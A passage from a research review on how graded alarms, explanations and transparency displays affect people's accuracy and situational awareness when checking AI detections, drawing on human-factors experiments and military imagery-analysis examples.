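If graded alarms help mainly by saving attention, they should help most when people have other tasks to do. The evidence for this is mixed. Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit in 1988 only when the workload was high, but they tested four people. Bustamante found a benefit in 2008 even when the workload was low. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reported no advantage for three alarm levels over two, although participants had a second task. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that system was a likelihood alarm, since its levels showed how far apart aircraft were.

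In a baggage-screening study with no second task, a graded alarm did badly with the most accurate system. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images. The students were split into three groups of six, whose software was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time respectively. Everyone used both an ordinary alarm, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe".

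The two alarms did not differ significantly when the software was 70% or 80% reliable. At 90%, people had a d′ of about 2.8 with the ordinary alarm. With the graded alarm they had only 1.87, below the 2.56 the software achieved alone, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems.

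The alarm's settings give that advice some support. Fewer than half of the bags marked "Warning" contained a forbidden item, so the best use of the extra levels for someone with no evidence of their own was to treat "Warning" as safe. That would have prevented five errors in 100 images with the 70% system, two with the 80% system and one with the 90% system. The extra levels could therefore help only a little when the software was good, but that doesn't explain why they did harm.

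Six people per group is too few to settle the matter. Zhou also recruited 21 students, excluded one and analysed 18, which leaves two unaccounted for. The excluded student had been less accurate than the software, but so was the 90% group on average with the graded alarm, at least by d′. No group had a second task, so the study can't show whether having one would have made the graded alarm useful.

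Imagery analysts nearly always have a second task, even if it is only the next image or the unmarked part of the current one. A graded alarm could free up time for that task by letting them accept high-confidence detections without a close look. In the chemical plant, 2 of the 16 red alarms were false, and people acted on most red alarms without inspecting the container. An analyst who did the same at the depot would probably report the container there as a truck.

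## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it shows them something they can check and that check tends to give a different result when the system is wrong. Heat maps often fail the second condition, because the colour usually falls on the object whether or not the label is right.

A list of the factors behind a detection can be more helpful for catching errors, because the analyst can compare each factor with the picture. People could make this kind of check with the charts in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, where rain symbols were missing.

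Suppose 80 of 100 detections are right, and an analyst rejects every detection whose explanation looks suspicious:

| What looks suspicious | Right detections affected | Wrong detections affected | Analyst's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map falls outside the object | 4 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% |
| A listed factor doesn't match the picture | 4 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% |

An analyst who accepted every detection would score 80%. In the first row, a wrong detection is twice as likely as a right one to look suspicious. But there are four times as many right detections, so the analyst rejects more right ones than wrong ones and scores slightly below 80%. In the second row, the analyst gains 12 points, and would still gain six after overlooking half of the mismatches.

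### Heat maps

Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, tested heat maps on a task similar to an analyst's. They used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps human trafficking investigators identify the hotel in a photograph. They recruited 54 people on a college campus, none of them expert image analysts, and gave each two easy photographs and two hard ones. For each photograph, the software returned a ranked list of similar pictures, and the participant chose and ranked the hotels that might match.

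Half the participants could also click on a result to see a heat map of the areas that had made the two pictures score as similar. A person scored 1 for ranking the right hotel first, a half for ranking it second, and so on down to 0 for leaving it out.

| | Easy, no heat maps | Easy, heat maps | Hard, no heat maps | Hard, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
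| Seconds per photograph | 98 | 119 | 162 | 180 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, but the experiment was small. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect on hard photographs could be anything from a loss of about 0.09 to a gain of about 0.21, so heat maps might still be useful on this task.

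Seven of the 27 people who could open a heat map with one click never did, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If the people who opened heat maps were also more careful in general, leaving out the others would have made the heat maps look more helpful than they were.

Two examples from the paper suggest why the heat maps did so little. In one, the colour covers a headboard and lamps that appear in both photographs, which come from the same hotel. In the other, it covers decorative scarves with different stripes on two beds in different hotels. The colour falls on furnishings in both cases, so the user still has to compare them.

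People with heat maps did seem to learn something about the software. They gave fewer vague answers than people without them when the researchers asked how the search worked, and more of them mentioned that it calculated similarity. But someone can understand how a system works in general without knowing whether it is wrong about a particular photograph. Among participants who already understood image search, those with heat maps were less confident on the hard photographs than those without, but no less accurate.

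Most of the earlier heat-map experiments that Wazzan and colleagues review were also discouraging. Kim and colleagues found that heat maps made people more confident without consistently helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chu and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy when people estimated ages from photographs. In an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heat maps helped people identify the features a classifier was using, but helped less with predicting its answers on new images, which is a different skill from judging whether an answer is right.

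Heat maps did better in an experiment where people trained the system as they used it. Vasu, Hu and colleagues, in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, asked 476 online workers to find everyday objects, such as spoons and ovens, in an archive of about 123,000 photographs. The software returned pictures resembling an example, and the worker marked them as relevant or irrelevant. The software learned from those marks and ranked the pictures again. Each worker did one search with heat maps and one without.

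To make a heat map, the software covered one square of a picture at a time and measured how much less the picture then resembled the example. The squares that made the most difference got the strongest colour. Without the map, a worker can see whether a kitchen scene contains a spoon, but not whether the software chose it because of the spoon or the table. If the colour is on the table, the worker can avoid marking the picture as a good example.

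For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found an average of 18.9 pictures when they had heat maps and 17.7 when they did not, which the researchers report as a gain of 6.5%. The gain was 3.9% for small objects. Heat maps did not help with objects in uncluttered scenes and may have done some harm.

The evidence that heat maps help in cluttered scenes is weak. The p-value was 0.09, which met the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but not the usual 0.05. They had also chosen the objects after a pilot study suggested that heat maps helped more in varied scenes. If the effect is real, it supports giving heat maps to people who correct and retrain detectors, but analysts who only have to accept or reject a box have less use for them.

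### Matching parts of two pictures

Another approach gives people pictures to compare. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents classifiers that label a picture by comparing it with labelled training pictures. The software finds the 50 training pictures that look most like the new one, reorders them by how closely small patches match patches in the new picture, and takes the most common label among the top 20.

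The explanation shows up to five training pictures with the chosen label. Boxes link parts of the new picture to the parts they matched, such as one bird's beak to another's. The software used these comparisons in reaching its answer, whereas some explanation methods produce a plausible account afterwards.

The researchers recruited about 700 people online, none of them experts. Some judged labels for everyday objects and others for 200 kinds of bird. Each person saw 30 pictures and decided whether the software's label for each was right. About half the labels were wrong, and everyone saw the software's confidence score. Each combination of display and task had about 60 people.

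The next table gives results for birds. The acceptance rate for whole pictures, d′, c and the last column are calculated from the published averages. "Matched parts" is the more successful of two versions.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c | Accuracy if 85% of labels were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 41% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 | 82.6% |
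| Whole training pictures | 96% | 33% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 | 86.8% |
| Training pictures with matched parts | 86% | 53% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 | 81.1% |

People caught many more mistakes when they could see the matched parts. The boxes themselves seem to have helped, because another group that saw the same kind of explanation without the boxes was only 65.7% accurate. This is the best-controlled comparison in the experiment because both groups judged the same classifier.

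Whole pictures made people less likely to catch mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the software chose those pictures for their overall resemblance to the new picture, so they looked convincing whether or not the label was right. In one example, the software labelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw whole pictures accepted the label, and all three who saw matched parts rejected it. The pictures with matched parts were more varied, and some boxes fell on the background, which may have helped people see that the match was poor.

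But much of the improvement came from people rejecting labels more readily, whether the labels were right or wrong. People who saw no explanation strongly tended to agree with the labels, even though half were wrong. If they had kept the same sensitivity (d′) but been only as inclined to agree as the matched-parts group, their accuracy would have risen to about 67.9%. That increase is slightly more than half of the 4.2-point gain.

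The bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time on ordinary test pictures, not 50%. The final column of the table gives the overall accuracy expected at that higher rate if people behaved the same way. Those who saw matched parts would be less accurate than those who saw no explanation, because they would reject too many right labels. Whole pictures, the worst display for catching errors, would give the best overall accuracy. Matched parts and no explanation would give equal accuracy if about 76% of labels were right. People might well behave differently if they met fewer mistakes, so the column is only a guide to how much the result depends on the share of wrong labels.

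With everyday objects, by contrast, people with no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%. Those shown matched parts scored 77% to 79%, and those shown whole pictures scored 76%. Showing the boxes made no significant difference. The groups used different classifiers, and people with no explanation may have done better partly because their classifier's mistakes were easier to spot.

Matched parts may have helped with birds and not with everyday objects because people know less about birds. Most people know what a toaster looks like, so boxes around its parts add little, but few can identify a flycatcher, so a close comparison with labelled examples gives them new evidence. An analyst might gain little from matched pictures of a common truck and more from pictures of a rare radar vehicle. The military vehicle suggestions in Zelnio and Fendley's experiment also came with reference images,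 but the experiment did not test the images separately.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the software decided the cases where it was most confident and left the rest to people. For everyday objects, this raised accuracy from an average of 85.8% for the software alone to 87.9%. For birds, accuracy stayed at 86.8%. Using the confidence score to decide which cases people should review may raise accuracy on some tasks, but only if people are better than the software at the cases they get.

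### Do explanations add anything to a confidence figure?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was an influential early test of whether explanations help people more than confidence alone. Participants decided whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some people saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

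People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words that had influenced the answer. Many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so the AI can often highlight words that support a wrong answer.

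Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no significant link between explanations and better results. But according to Pharmer and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that more transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that it made people depend more on the system. Transparency here covers any display of a system's goals, reasoning or expected outcomes.

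That extra dependence could explain some of the gain in accuracy, since accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, raises accuracy when most of the advice is right.

The two meta-analyses also covered different kinds of display. Some of the transparent displays in Sargent and colleagues' analysis showed the raw data behind the advice, which gives people evidence they can check. Highlighted words and heat maps only point to evidence that people already have.

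### Showing the system's calculations

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such information is useful in itself or only as support for a recommendation. In a version of the task of choosing between two uncrewed vehicles, 142 students each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

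The researchers also divided the students into three groups:

- **No extra information:** students saw the map, the vehicles' figures and the conditions that might affect them.
- **Scores:** students also saw bar charts of the scores the software had calculated for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others.
- **Scores and workings:** students also saw which conditions the software had included, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

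The software sometimes overlooked a condition or got its effect wrong. Students who saw only the scores had to redo the calculation to find these errors, while those who also saw the workings could notice a missing symbol or a wrong number.

Recommendations raised average accuracy from 85% to 89%. Among students who had a recommendation, those who also had either kind of extra information were 91% accurate, which was about 4.5 points better than those without it, judging by the published effect size. The extra information made no significant difference for students who had no recommendation.

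Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information helped only when it accompanied a recommendation, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The gain was significant with a recommendation and not significant without one, but that does not prove that the gains differ, and a direct test found no significant difference between them. The results do count against the idea that people would make better decisions if they got the information without a recommendation.

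Students checked the information slightly more carefully when they had no recommendation. After each mission, those with extra information had to say whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Showing students the workings as well as the scores did not significantly improve their choices or their ability to spot wrong information, compared with showing the scores alone. The clearest benefit was speed. Students took an average of 19.9 seconds to reach a correct decision with the scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with the workings as well. Students with no extra information were faster still, at 14.2 seconds.

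To benefit from spotting an error, students also had to work out whether it was large enough to change which vehicle was better. Many errors were too small to do so, and the recommendation was wrong only about half the time when the software's information contained an error. A student who rejected the recommendation after seeing any error would therefore have done little or no better than one who accepted every recommendation.

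The same would be true of a detector's list of factors. An analyst might notice that the software has recorded a truck's length as 12 metres when the image suggests 10. That is an error, but the object may still be a truck.

A more detailed display also helped in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*. It made people faster and more accurate, and lowered their reported workload. The experiment's trust feedback, which told some people to check the display carefully, did not add to that benefit.

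*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some earlier studies found that transparency did not improve accuracy. It also cites a case in which people became less accurate because they agreed with the system too readily.

### Letting people choose the explanation

People might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The students again chose between two vehicles, with advice that was right 80% of the time. In some missions the researchers decided whether students saw a simple or a detailed display, and in others the students decided.

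Students asked for the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although the only downside was the effort of reading it. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it and 16 always did.

In the first experiment, students were more likely to ask for details on missions they had rated as difficult, which suggests they were using the details sensibly. But they didn't ask significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of the time on high-risk missions and 37% on low-risk ones). An agency shouldn't assume that analysts will open explanations more often for the detections that matter most, although a small payment is a poor stand-in for the consequences of a strike.

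Having a choice did not make students more accurate in either experiment. In the first, it also increased their workload. The results for that experiment show what the details did:

| | Simple display | Detailed display | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Response bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Having the detailed display, or being able to ask for it, made students more willing to agree with the program. They accepted more of its correct advice, but their ability to tell correct advice from wrong (sensitivity, or d′) did not change significantly. Neither did the share of wrong advice they rejected, which was highest with the simple display.

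The second experiment removed some features that might have weakened the detailed display's effect, such as switching between the two displays from one mission to the next. Students decided faster with the detailed display, but again did not use the advice more accurately overall. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined their research group's vehicle experiments, detailed displays improved accuracy on average. The benefit may therefore be real but too small or variable to appear in every experiment.

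An explanation can also come before the task. Pharmer and colleagues told students that their ship software now took account of navigation rules. One of those rules favoured turning right, and students' behaviour changed when the software advised turning left. They accepted 61% of its correct left-turn advice, compared with 48% in the experiment with the older software. They may have stopped overruling the software because they knew it had already considered the rules.

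Analysts could make a similar mistake. An analyst might reject a roadside detection because containers often stand beside the road at this depot, without knowing that the detector had already lowered its score because of the location. A short note on the factors that affect the detector's score could prevent this without adding anything to the screen.

### Strike decisions by Israeli military personnel

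The largest recent experiment on explanations in military targeting did not measure whether people caught the system's errors. *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments in which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the research as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

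The researchers compared recommendations from the AI with recommendations from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

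That information may have been source data. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the research, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. If so, participants received evidence about the target, which would be useful whether a person or a computer made the recommendation but would not necessarily explain how the AI had weighed that evidence.

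The comment also suggests that the first experiment had no such data. If so, the evidence for the effect of the added detail comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

Shereshevsky describes participants' willingness to approve a strike, not whether they could tell a sound recommendation from a mistaken one. According to the abstract, the explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", but someone can think carefully about a mistaken recommendation and still approve it.

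Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, meaning that participants did not favour the AI over human officers. They could still have accepted many of its mistakes, as long as they accepted at least as many from people. To measure this, researchers could add known errors to the replica, such as a civilian vehicle labelled as a rocket launcher, and count how many participants reject them with and without the source data. They would also need to include correct recommendations, because people would catch every error if a display made them reject everything.

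## Do these displays improve situational awareness?

Displays that show a system's reasoning or predictions sometimes improve situational awareness, but about as often they make no measurable difference. Most experiments tested people only on what the display showed. Very few measured awareness while people accepted or rejected a system's advice, as analysts do with AI detections.

### Why accuracy and awareness can move apart

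An analyst who spends longer on the boxes has less time for the rest of the picture. Suppose an analyst has 60 seconds for the image of the depot, checks all ten boxes first, and then searches for anything the software missed. In a simple model of visual search, the chance of finding the truck under the net after t seconds might be

chance = 1 − e^(−t/30)

Three displays could then have these effects, using invented figures for the time and accuracy on each box:

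| Display | Seconds per box | Boxes judged correctly | Seconds left to search | Chance of finding the hidden truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 3 | 8 of 10 | 30 | 63% |
| Boxes with detailed explanations | 5 | 9 of 10 | 10 | 28% |
| Boxes with simple colours | 2 | 8 of 10 | 40 | 74% |

The explanations make the analyst more accurate on the boxes but much less likely to find the eighth truck. The colours don't improve accuracy on the boxes, but they leave the analyst more time to search. If an experiment scored only the boxes, the explanations would rank first.

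People can also judge objects well without taking in much of the scene. Schulze and colleagues found this in a maritime simulation in which participants had no software to help them. Participants had to classify each of 30 vessels as a suspect if at least five of its seven listed features looked suspicious. After each 12-minute scenario, they answered true-or-false questions about what had happened.

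| Scenario | Vessels classified correctly | Awareness questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A: damaged sensors | 80% | 61% |
| B: enemy blockade | 77% | 67% |
| C: infiltration during a rescue | 85% | 59% |

People answered an average of 62% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a quarter of the answers. They were also overconfident about their answers in every scenario.

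Awareness was lowest in the scenario where people classified vessels best, and highest where they classified them worst. The differences in awareness were not statistically significant, so this pattern may be due to chance. But the gap between the two columns is large, partly because people can do the task by counting suspicious features without understanding what the vessels are doing. The questions also came at the end, so people may have gotten some wrong because they had forgotten the answers.

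When people misclassified a vessel, they usually chose a class one step less threatening, calling suspects "uncertain" and uncertain vessels "friendly". Of the vessels they called suspect, 93% to 96% really were. Schulze and colleagues plan to add an aid that learns from experts' decisions and estimates its own reliability. They can compare people's performance with the aid against these results to judge whether it helps, including whether people recognise more of the suspects.

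### The SAT model

Much of the research on displays and awareness uses the Situation-awareness Agent-based Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model sorts what a display could show about an "agent", such as a robot or planning program, into three levels that correspond to the three parts of situational awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

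| Level | What the display shows about the system | Possible example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | It is looking for trucks and has labelled box C as one |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | Box C is twelve metres long, has a flat top and is beside a road |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The trucks will probably leave by the northern road before dawn |

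Designers usually make the levels cumulative, so a Level 3 display also includes Levels 1 and 2. The model lists what to show but doesn't specify how to show it or how much a person can absorb.

It also fits a planning robot better than an object detector. A detector that only labels trucks has no plans and predicts nothing, so its Level 3 display might contain only a confidence figure. Even that figure fits Level 3 poorly, because it describes uncertainty about what is in the picture now, while Level 3 is mainly about the future.

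The bigger difficulty is that all three levels concern the system's interpretation of the scene. An analyst could understand that interpretation perfectly and still mistake the container for a truck and miss the truck under the net at the depot. Understanding the system better improves awareness of the scene only when the interpretation is correct, or when knowing how the system produced it helps the analyst notice that it is wrong.

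### The Army ground-vehicle experiment

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the three levels with 45 US college students. The students watched a map on which a simulated robotic vehicle travelled with a squad of soldiers. They didn't control it. Fifteen students used each display:

- **Status only:** four icons turned green, yellow or red to show the condition of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications.
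- **Status and reasoning:** the map also showed red and green zones for shelling, communications and terrain, which could harm or help the vehicle.
- **Status, reasoning and projections:** a second set of icons predicted the vehicle's condition at the end of the route, and fainter zones were less certain.

Each student answered eight questions 18 times over six scenarios. These are the average scores:

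| Question | Status only | With reasoning | With reasoning and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
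| What type of hazard did the vehicle last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The last three rows show large gains, but the status-only group had no hazard zones on its map, so the right answer for that group would have been "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left out the questions in those rows when they compared all three groups. They also dropped the question about stops for statistical reasons.

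On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The report's abstract says there were no significant differences in awareness, but its results section reports a significant one (p = 0.014) as partial support for the idea that awareness rises with transparency. The two statements refer to different tests. The significant result came from testing all four scores together, which can detect different patterns of strengths and weaknesses even when the averages match. Follow-up tests found no significant difference on any single question. The averages give no reason to think that the more detailed displays improved awareness of what all three groups could see.

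Adding projections to reasoning also made no significant difference to awareness. But none of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting the benefit projections should bring.

The excluded questions still matter, because someone who needs to know why a vehicle lost communications is better off with a map that shows a jamming zone. But this benefit comes from seeing more of the scene, so it is weak evidence about whether explaining a system's reasoning helps. A depot display that added known roads and fences might help an analyst in the same way without explaining any detections.

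Students' opinions of the display did not match how well they answered questions. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts had been useful, 11 of the 15 students with the reasoning display named the hazard zones. Only three of the 15 with projections did, and none named the predictions or the uncertain zones. Most said they had used the status icons. Yet the projections group answered the hazard questions about as well as the reasoning group.

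The extra information did not measurably raise workload. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the experiment as a pilot because each group had only 15 students, whose only task was to watch and answer questions.

### What the reviews found

Reviews of transparency research have found few direct measurements of situational awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), written for Australia's defence science agency, covers five experiments, and only one had measured situational awareness.

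The next few years brought more. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Nine measured situational awareness. Five of those reported some improvement and the other four found none:

| Task | Effect of more transparency on awareness |
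|---|---|
| Supervising drones (two studies) | Improved |
| Monitoring a robot in a squad | Understanding and anticipation improved |
| Planning joint helicopter and drone missions | Improved on one measure but not on another |
| Running a simulated nuclear plant (three experiments) | Improved in one experiment, unchanged in two |
| Four other studies | No effect found |

No study reported a fall in awareness. This is encouraging, but a finding of no effect is often weak evidence in this field because some of the 17 studies had as few as ten participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect across the studies because many papers left out the necessary statistics.

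In the helicopter study, the display improved awareness on SAGAT, which tests what people know, but not on SART, which asks them to rate their own awareness. A designer who used only SART would have missed the improvement. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may mainly reflect how confident people are in their awareness.

The largest gap in the evidence on awareness is for the task most like reviewing detections, which is evaluating a system's proposals. People did this in six of the 17 studies, for example by judging a plan for using drones. Several of these studies found that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. Of the six, only the helicopter study measured awareness, and its results conflicted. So the reviews give some reason to expect better decisions about advice, but almost no reason to expect better awareness as well.

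In more recent work with professionals, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and shallow water (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this kind of task affected awareness and performance but not mental workload.

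### Where the information appears

In the nuclear experiments in the 2022 review, Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed control-room operators on a simulated plant. The results suggest that the position of the extra information can matter as much as its content.

In the first two experiments, the extra information described individual pieces of equipment, and much of it appeared beside that equipment on the operators' normal screens. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more of them and reported a lower workload. Their awareness ratings improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

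In the third experiment, a program ran much of the plant by itself, and separate screens showed what it was doing and had done. Operators with those screens scored no higher on awareness. They also noticed fewer unusual changes in the plant and checked its condition less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch both the plant and the program, and that the separate screens distracted them.

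This is the clearest sign in the review that a display about a system can distract people from the thing the system is working on. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the separate screens may not be the only cause. The equivalent for an analyst would be reading a side panel of confidence figures and explanations instead of searching the image. Putting the same information beside each box would keep the analyst's eyes on the image, although it could cover something important.

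### Uncertainty on a tactical map

The evidence is mixed on how showing uncertainty, as a confidence figure does, affects awareness. Only one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed measured awareness. In it, people monitoring a squad robot had better awareness when they could see its reasoning and predictions, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm people. But in the 2022 review, the squad-robot study that found a benefit included uncertainty in its display.

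*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared two ways of displaying uncertainty about targets that software had identified. The researchers simulated a battle and fed it into a military map application called the Tactical Awareness Kit. One design always showed the probabilities for each target's identity in a label beside the target. The other showed the target as a dot, and users had to hover over it to see the probabilities. The simulation paused at decision points so that the researchers could test users' awareness.

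Situational awareness was highest with the labels. The researchers point out that labels ensured people read every probability, whereas people using dots could miss any they didn't hover over.

The study tested people, but only a small sample, and the researchers present its main contribution as a repeatable way to compare such designs. It is weak evidence that labels are better, and even weaker evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that showing uncertainty improves military decisions.

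The result might also change on a busier map. Labels are easy to read with eight targets, but 200 labels would overlap and hide the terrain. Dots would leave the map clear, though hovering over 200 of them for two seconds each would take nearly seven minutes. A designer could combine the two by labelling only the targets whose identity is in doubt, but someone would have to decide how much doubt warrants a label.

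### Highlighted targets and a second task

"Attentional tunnelling" means concentrating so much on one thing that other important things go unnoticed. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* warns that imperfect target-recognition software can cause it and reduce situational awareness. Such warnings are based partly on studies of radiologists, who sometimes stopped searching a scan too early when software had marked part of it.

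*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) tested whether a softer highlight would reduce the problem. Forty male US soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality and used camouflage to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in the windows of nearby buildings. Each soldier did the task with a yellow box around the figure, with a soft yellow glow around it, and with no highlight.

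Neither highlight showed how confident the software was or whether the figure was an enemy. The software also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians walking around the scene.

The researchers found no overall sign of tunnelling. Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in windows, taking about 1.3 seconds, and neither result differed significantly between the three displays. The highlights didn't help with the main task, as soldiers noticed the approaching figure no sooner with them and made about as many mistakes about which side it was on.

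One result does hint that the soft glow may worsen tunnelling. Some civilians appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, when tunnelling should be strongest. With the soft glow, soldiers reported 81% of these civilians, compared with 90% of those whose appearance did not depend on where they were looking. The gap was smaller with the other displays. The test for a difference between displays was borderline (p = 0.05) and was one of many in the paper, so the result could easily be due to chance.

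If the effect is real, the glow itself may be the cause. It had a grainy texture, and several soldiers said it hurt their eyes. They rated the task as more frustrating with the glow than with no highlight. They also spent more time looking at roads, buildings and sky, and less looking at the figure, the civilians and the windows. So looking away from a target doesn't by itself improve awareness. Soft highlights helped people find restaurants in Kneusel and Mozer's satellite experiment, but that experiment used still images and a different kind of tint.

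The second task was also too easy for its results to rule out tunnelling. Civilians appeared in the same four windows, moved to attract attention, and turned up in about 80% of trials. Soldiers often reported them without looking directly at them. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that civilians appeared so often that reporting them may have become a predictable second job. A truck under a net, by contrast, doesn't move, and nobody has told the analyst to expect it. The task also measured only perception, since soldiers did not have to work out what a civilian's presence meant or what might happen next.

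### Alerts from search drones

A Danish experiment tested explanations in a task closer to imagery analysis. Five of its eight participants were from the national emergency management agency. Each participant watched a map as five simulated drones searched for a missing person. For each alert, they decided whether to ignore it or mark the object for inspection. Opening an alert filled the screen with a photograph and a red box, alongside a description of the missing person.

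In half of the sessions, the alert also listed the type of object, its colours and the software's confidence that it had the type right. This extra information did not significantly change speed (about 3.7 seconds per alert with it and 3.8 without) or workload. People may have ignored more objects that deserved inspection when they had the extra information, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the researchers themselves had decided which objects deserved inspection.

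The experiment did not measure situational awareness, but it suggests how a confidence figure could distort it. The figure showed the software's confidence in its label for an object, such as "clothing". From participants' comments, the researchers suspected that some had read it as the chance that the object was connected to the missing person. Someone who made this mistake while searching for a man in black could correctly perceive a red jacket in a photograph but misunderstand its significance, taking "clothing, 97%" as a strong lead.

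An analyst at the depot could make the same mistake with box A. Its score of 0.96 concerns only whether the object is a truck, not whether the truck belongs to a supply unit or is about to leave. All eight participants in the Danish experiment still preferred the alerts with explanations.

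## When do these displays mislead?

A display can mislead analysts even when its confidence figures are accurate on average. The risk is greatest when an object is unlike anything in the system's training data, when the system has missed an object, or when analysts have stopped checking the system's answers or don't know enough to check them.

### Vehicles the model has never seen

Suppose a new type of rocket launcher arrives at the depot, and the classifier has learned only three classes: truck, car and tank. Many classifiers turn their raw numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

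s(truck) = e^(z for truck) / (e^(z for truck) + e^(z for car) + e^(z for tank))

For an ordinary truck, the three values of z might be 6, 3 and 2, which gives "truck" a score of 0.94. The launcher doesn't look much like any of the three classes, so its values might be 1, −2 and −3. It also scores 0.94 for "truck", because the formula depends only on the differences between the values. The three scores have to add up to 1, so they can't show that an object belongs to none of the classes.

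Detectors that score each class separately can make the same mistake. They learn which features, such as wheels and a long flat body, distinguish trucks from the other things in their training pictures. The launcher has those features too, and the detector was not trained to lower the truck score for launch tubes.

Temperature scaling wouldn't solve this, because it would lower the scores of real trucks along with the launcher's. Some designers instead train the classifier on extra pictures from outside its classes, so that it learns to give such pictures low confidence. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory call classifiers trained this way "calibrated classification models". *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* adds a separate module that estimates whether the classifier's label is right. The system uses that estimate to decide when to ask a person for help.

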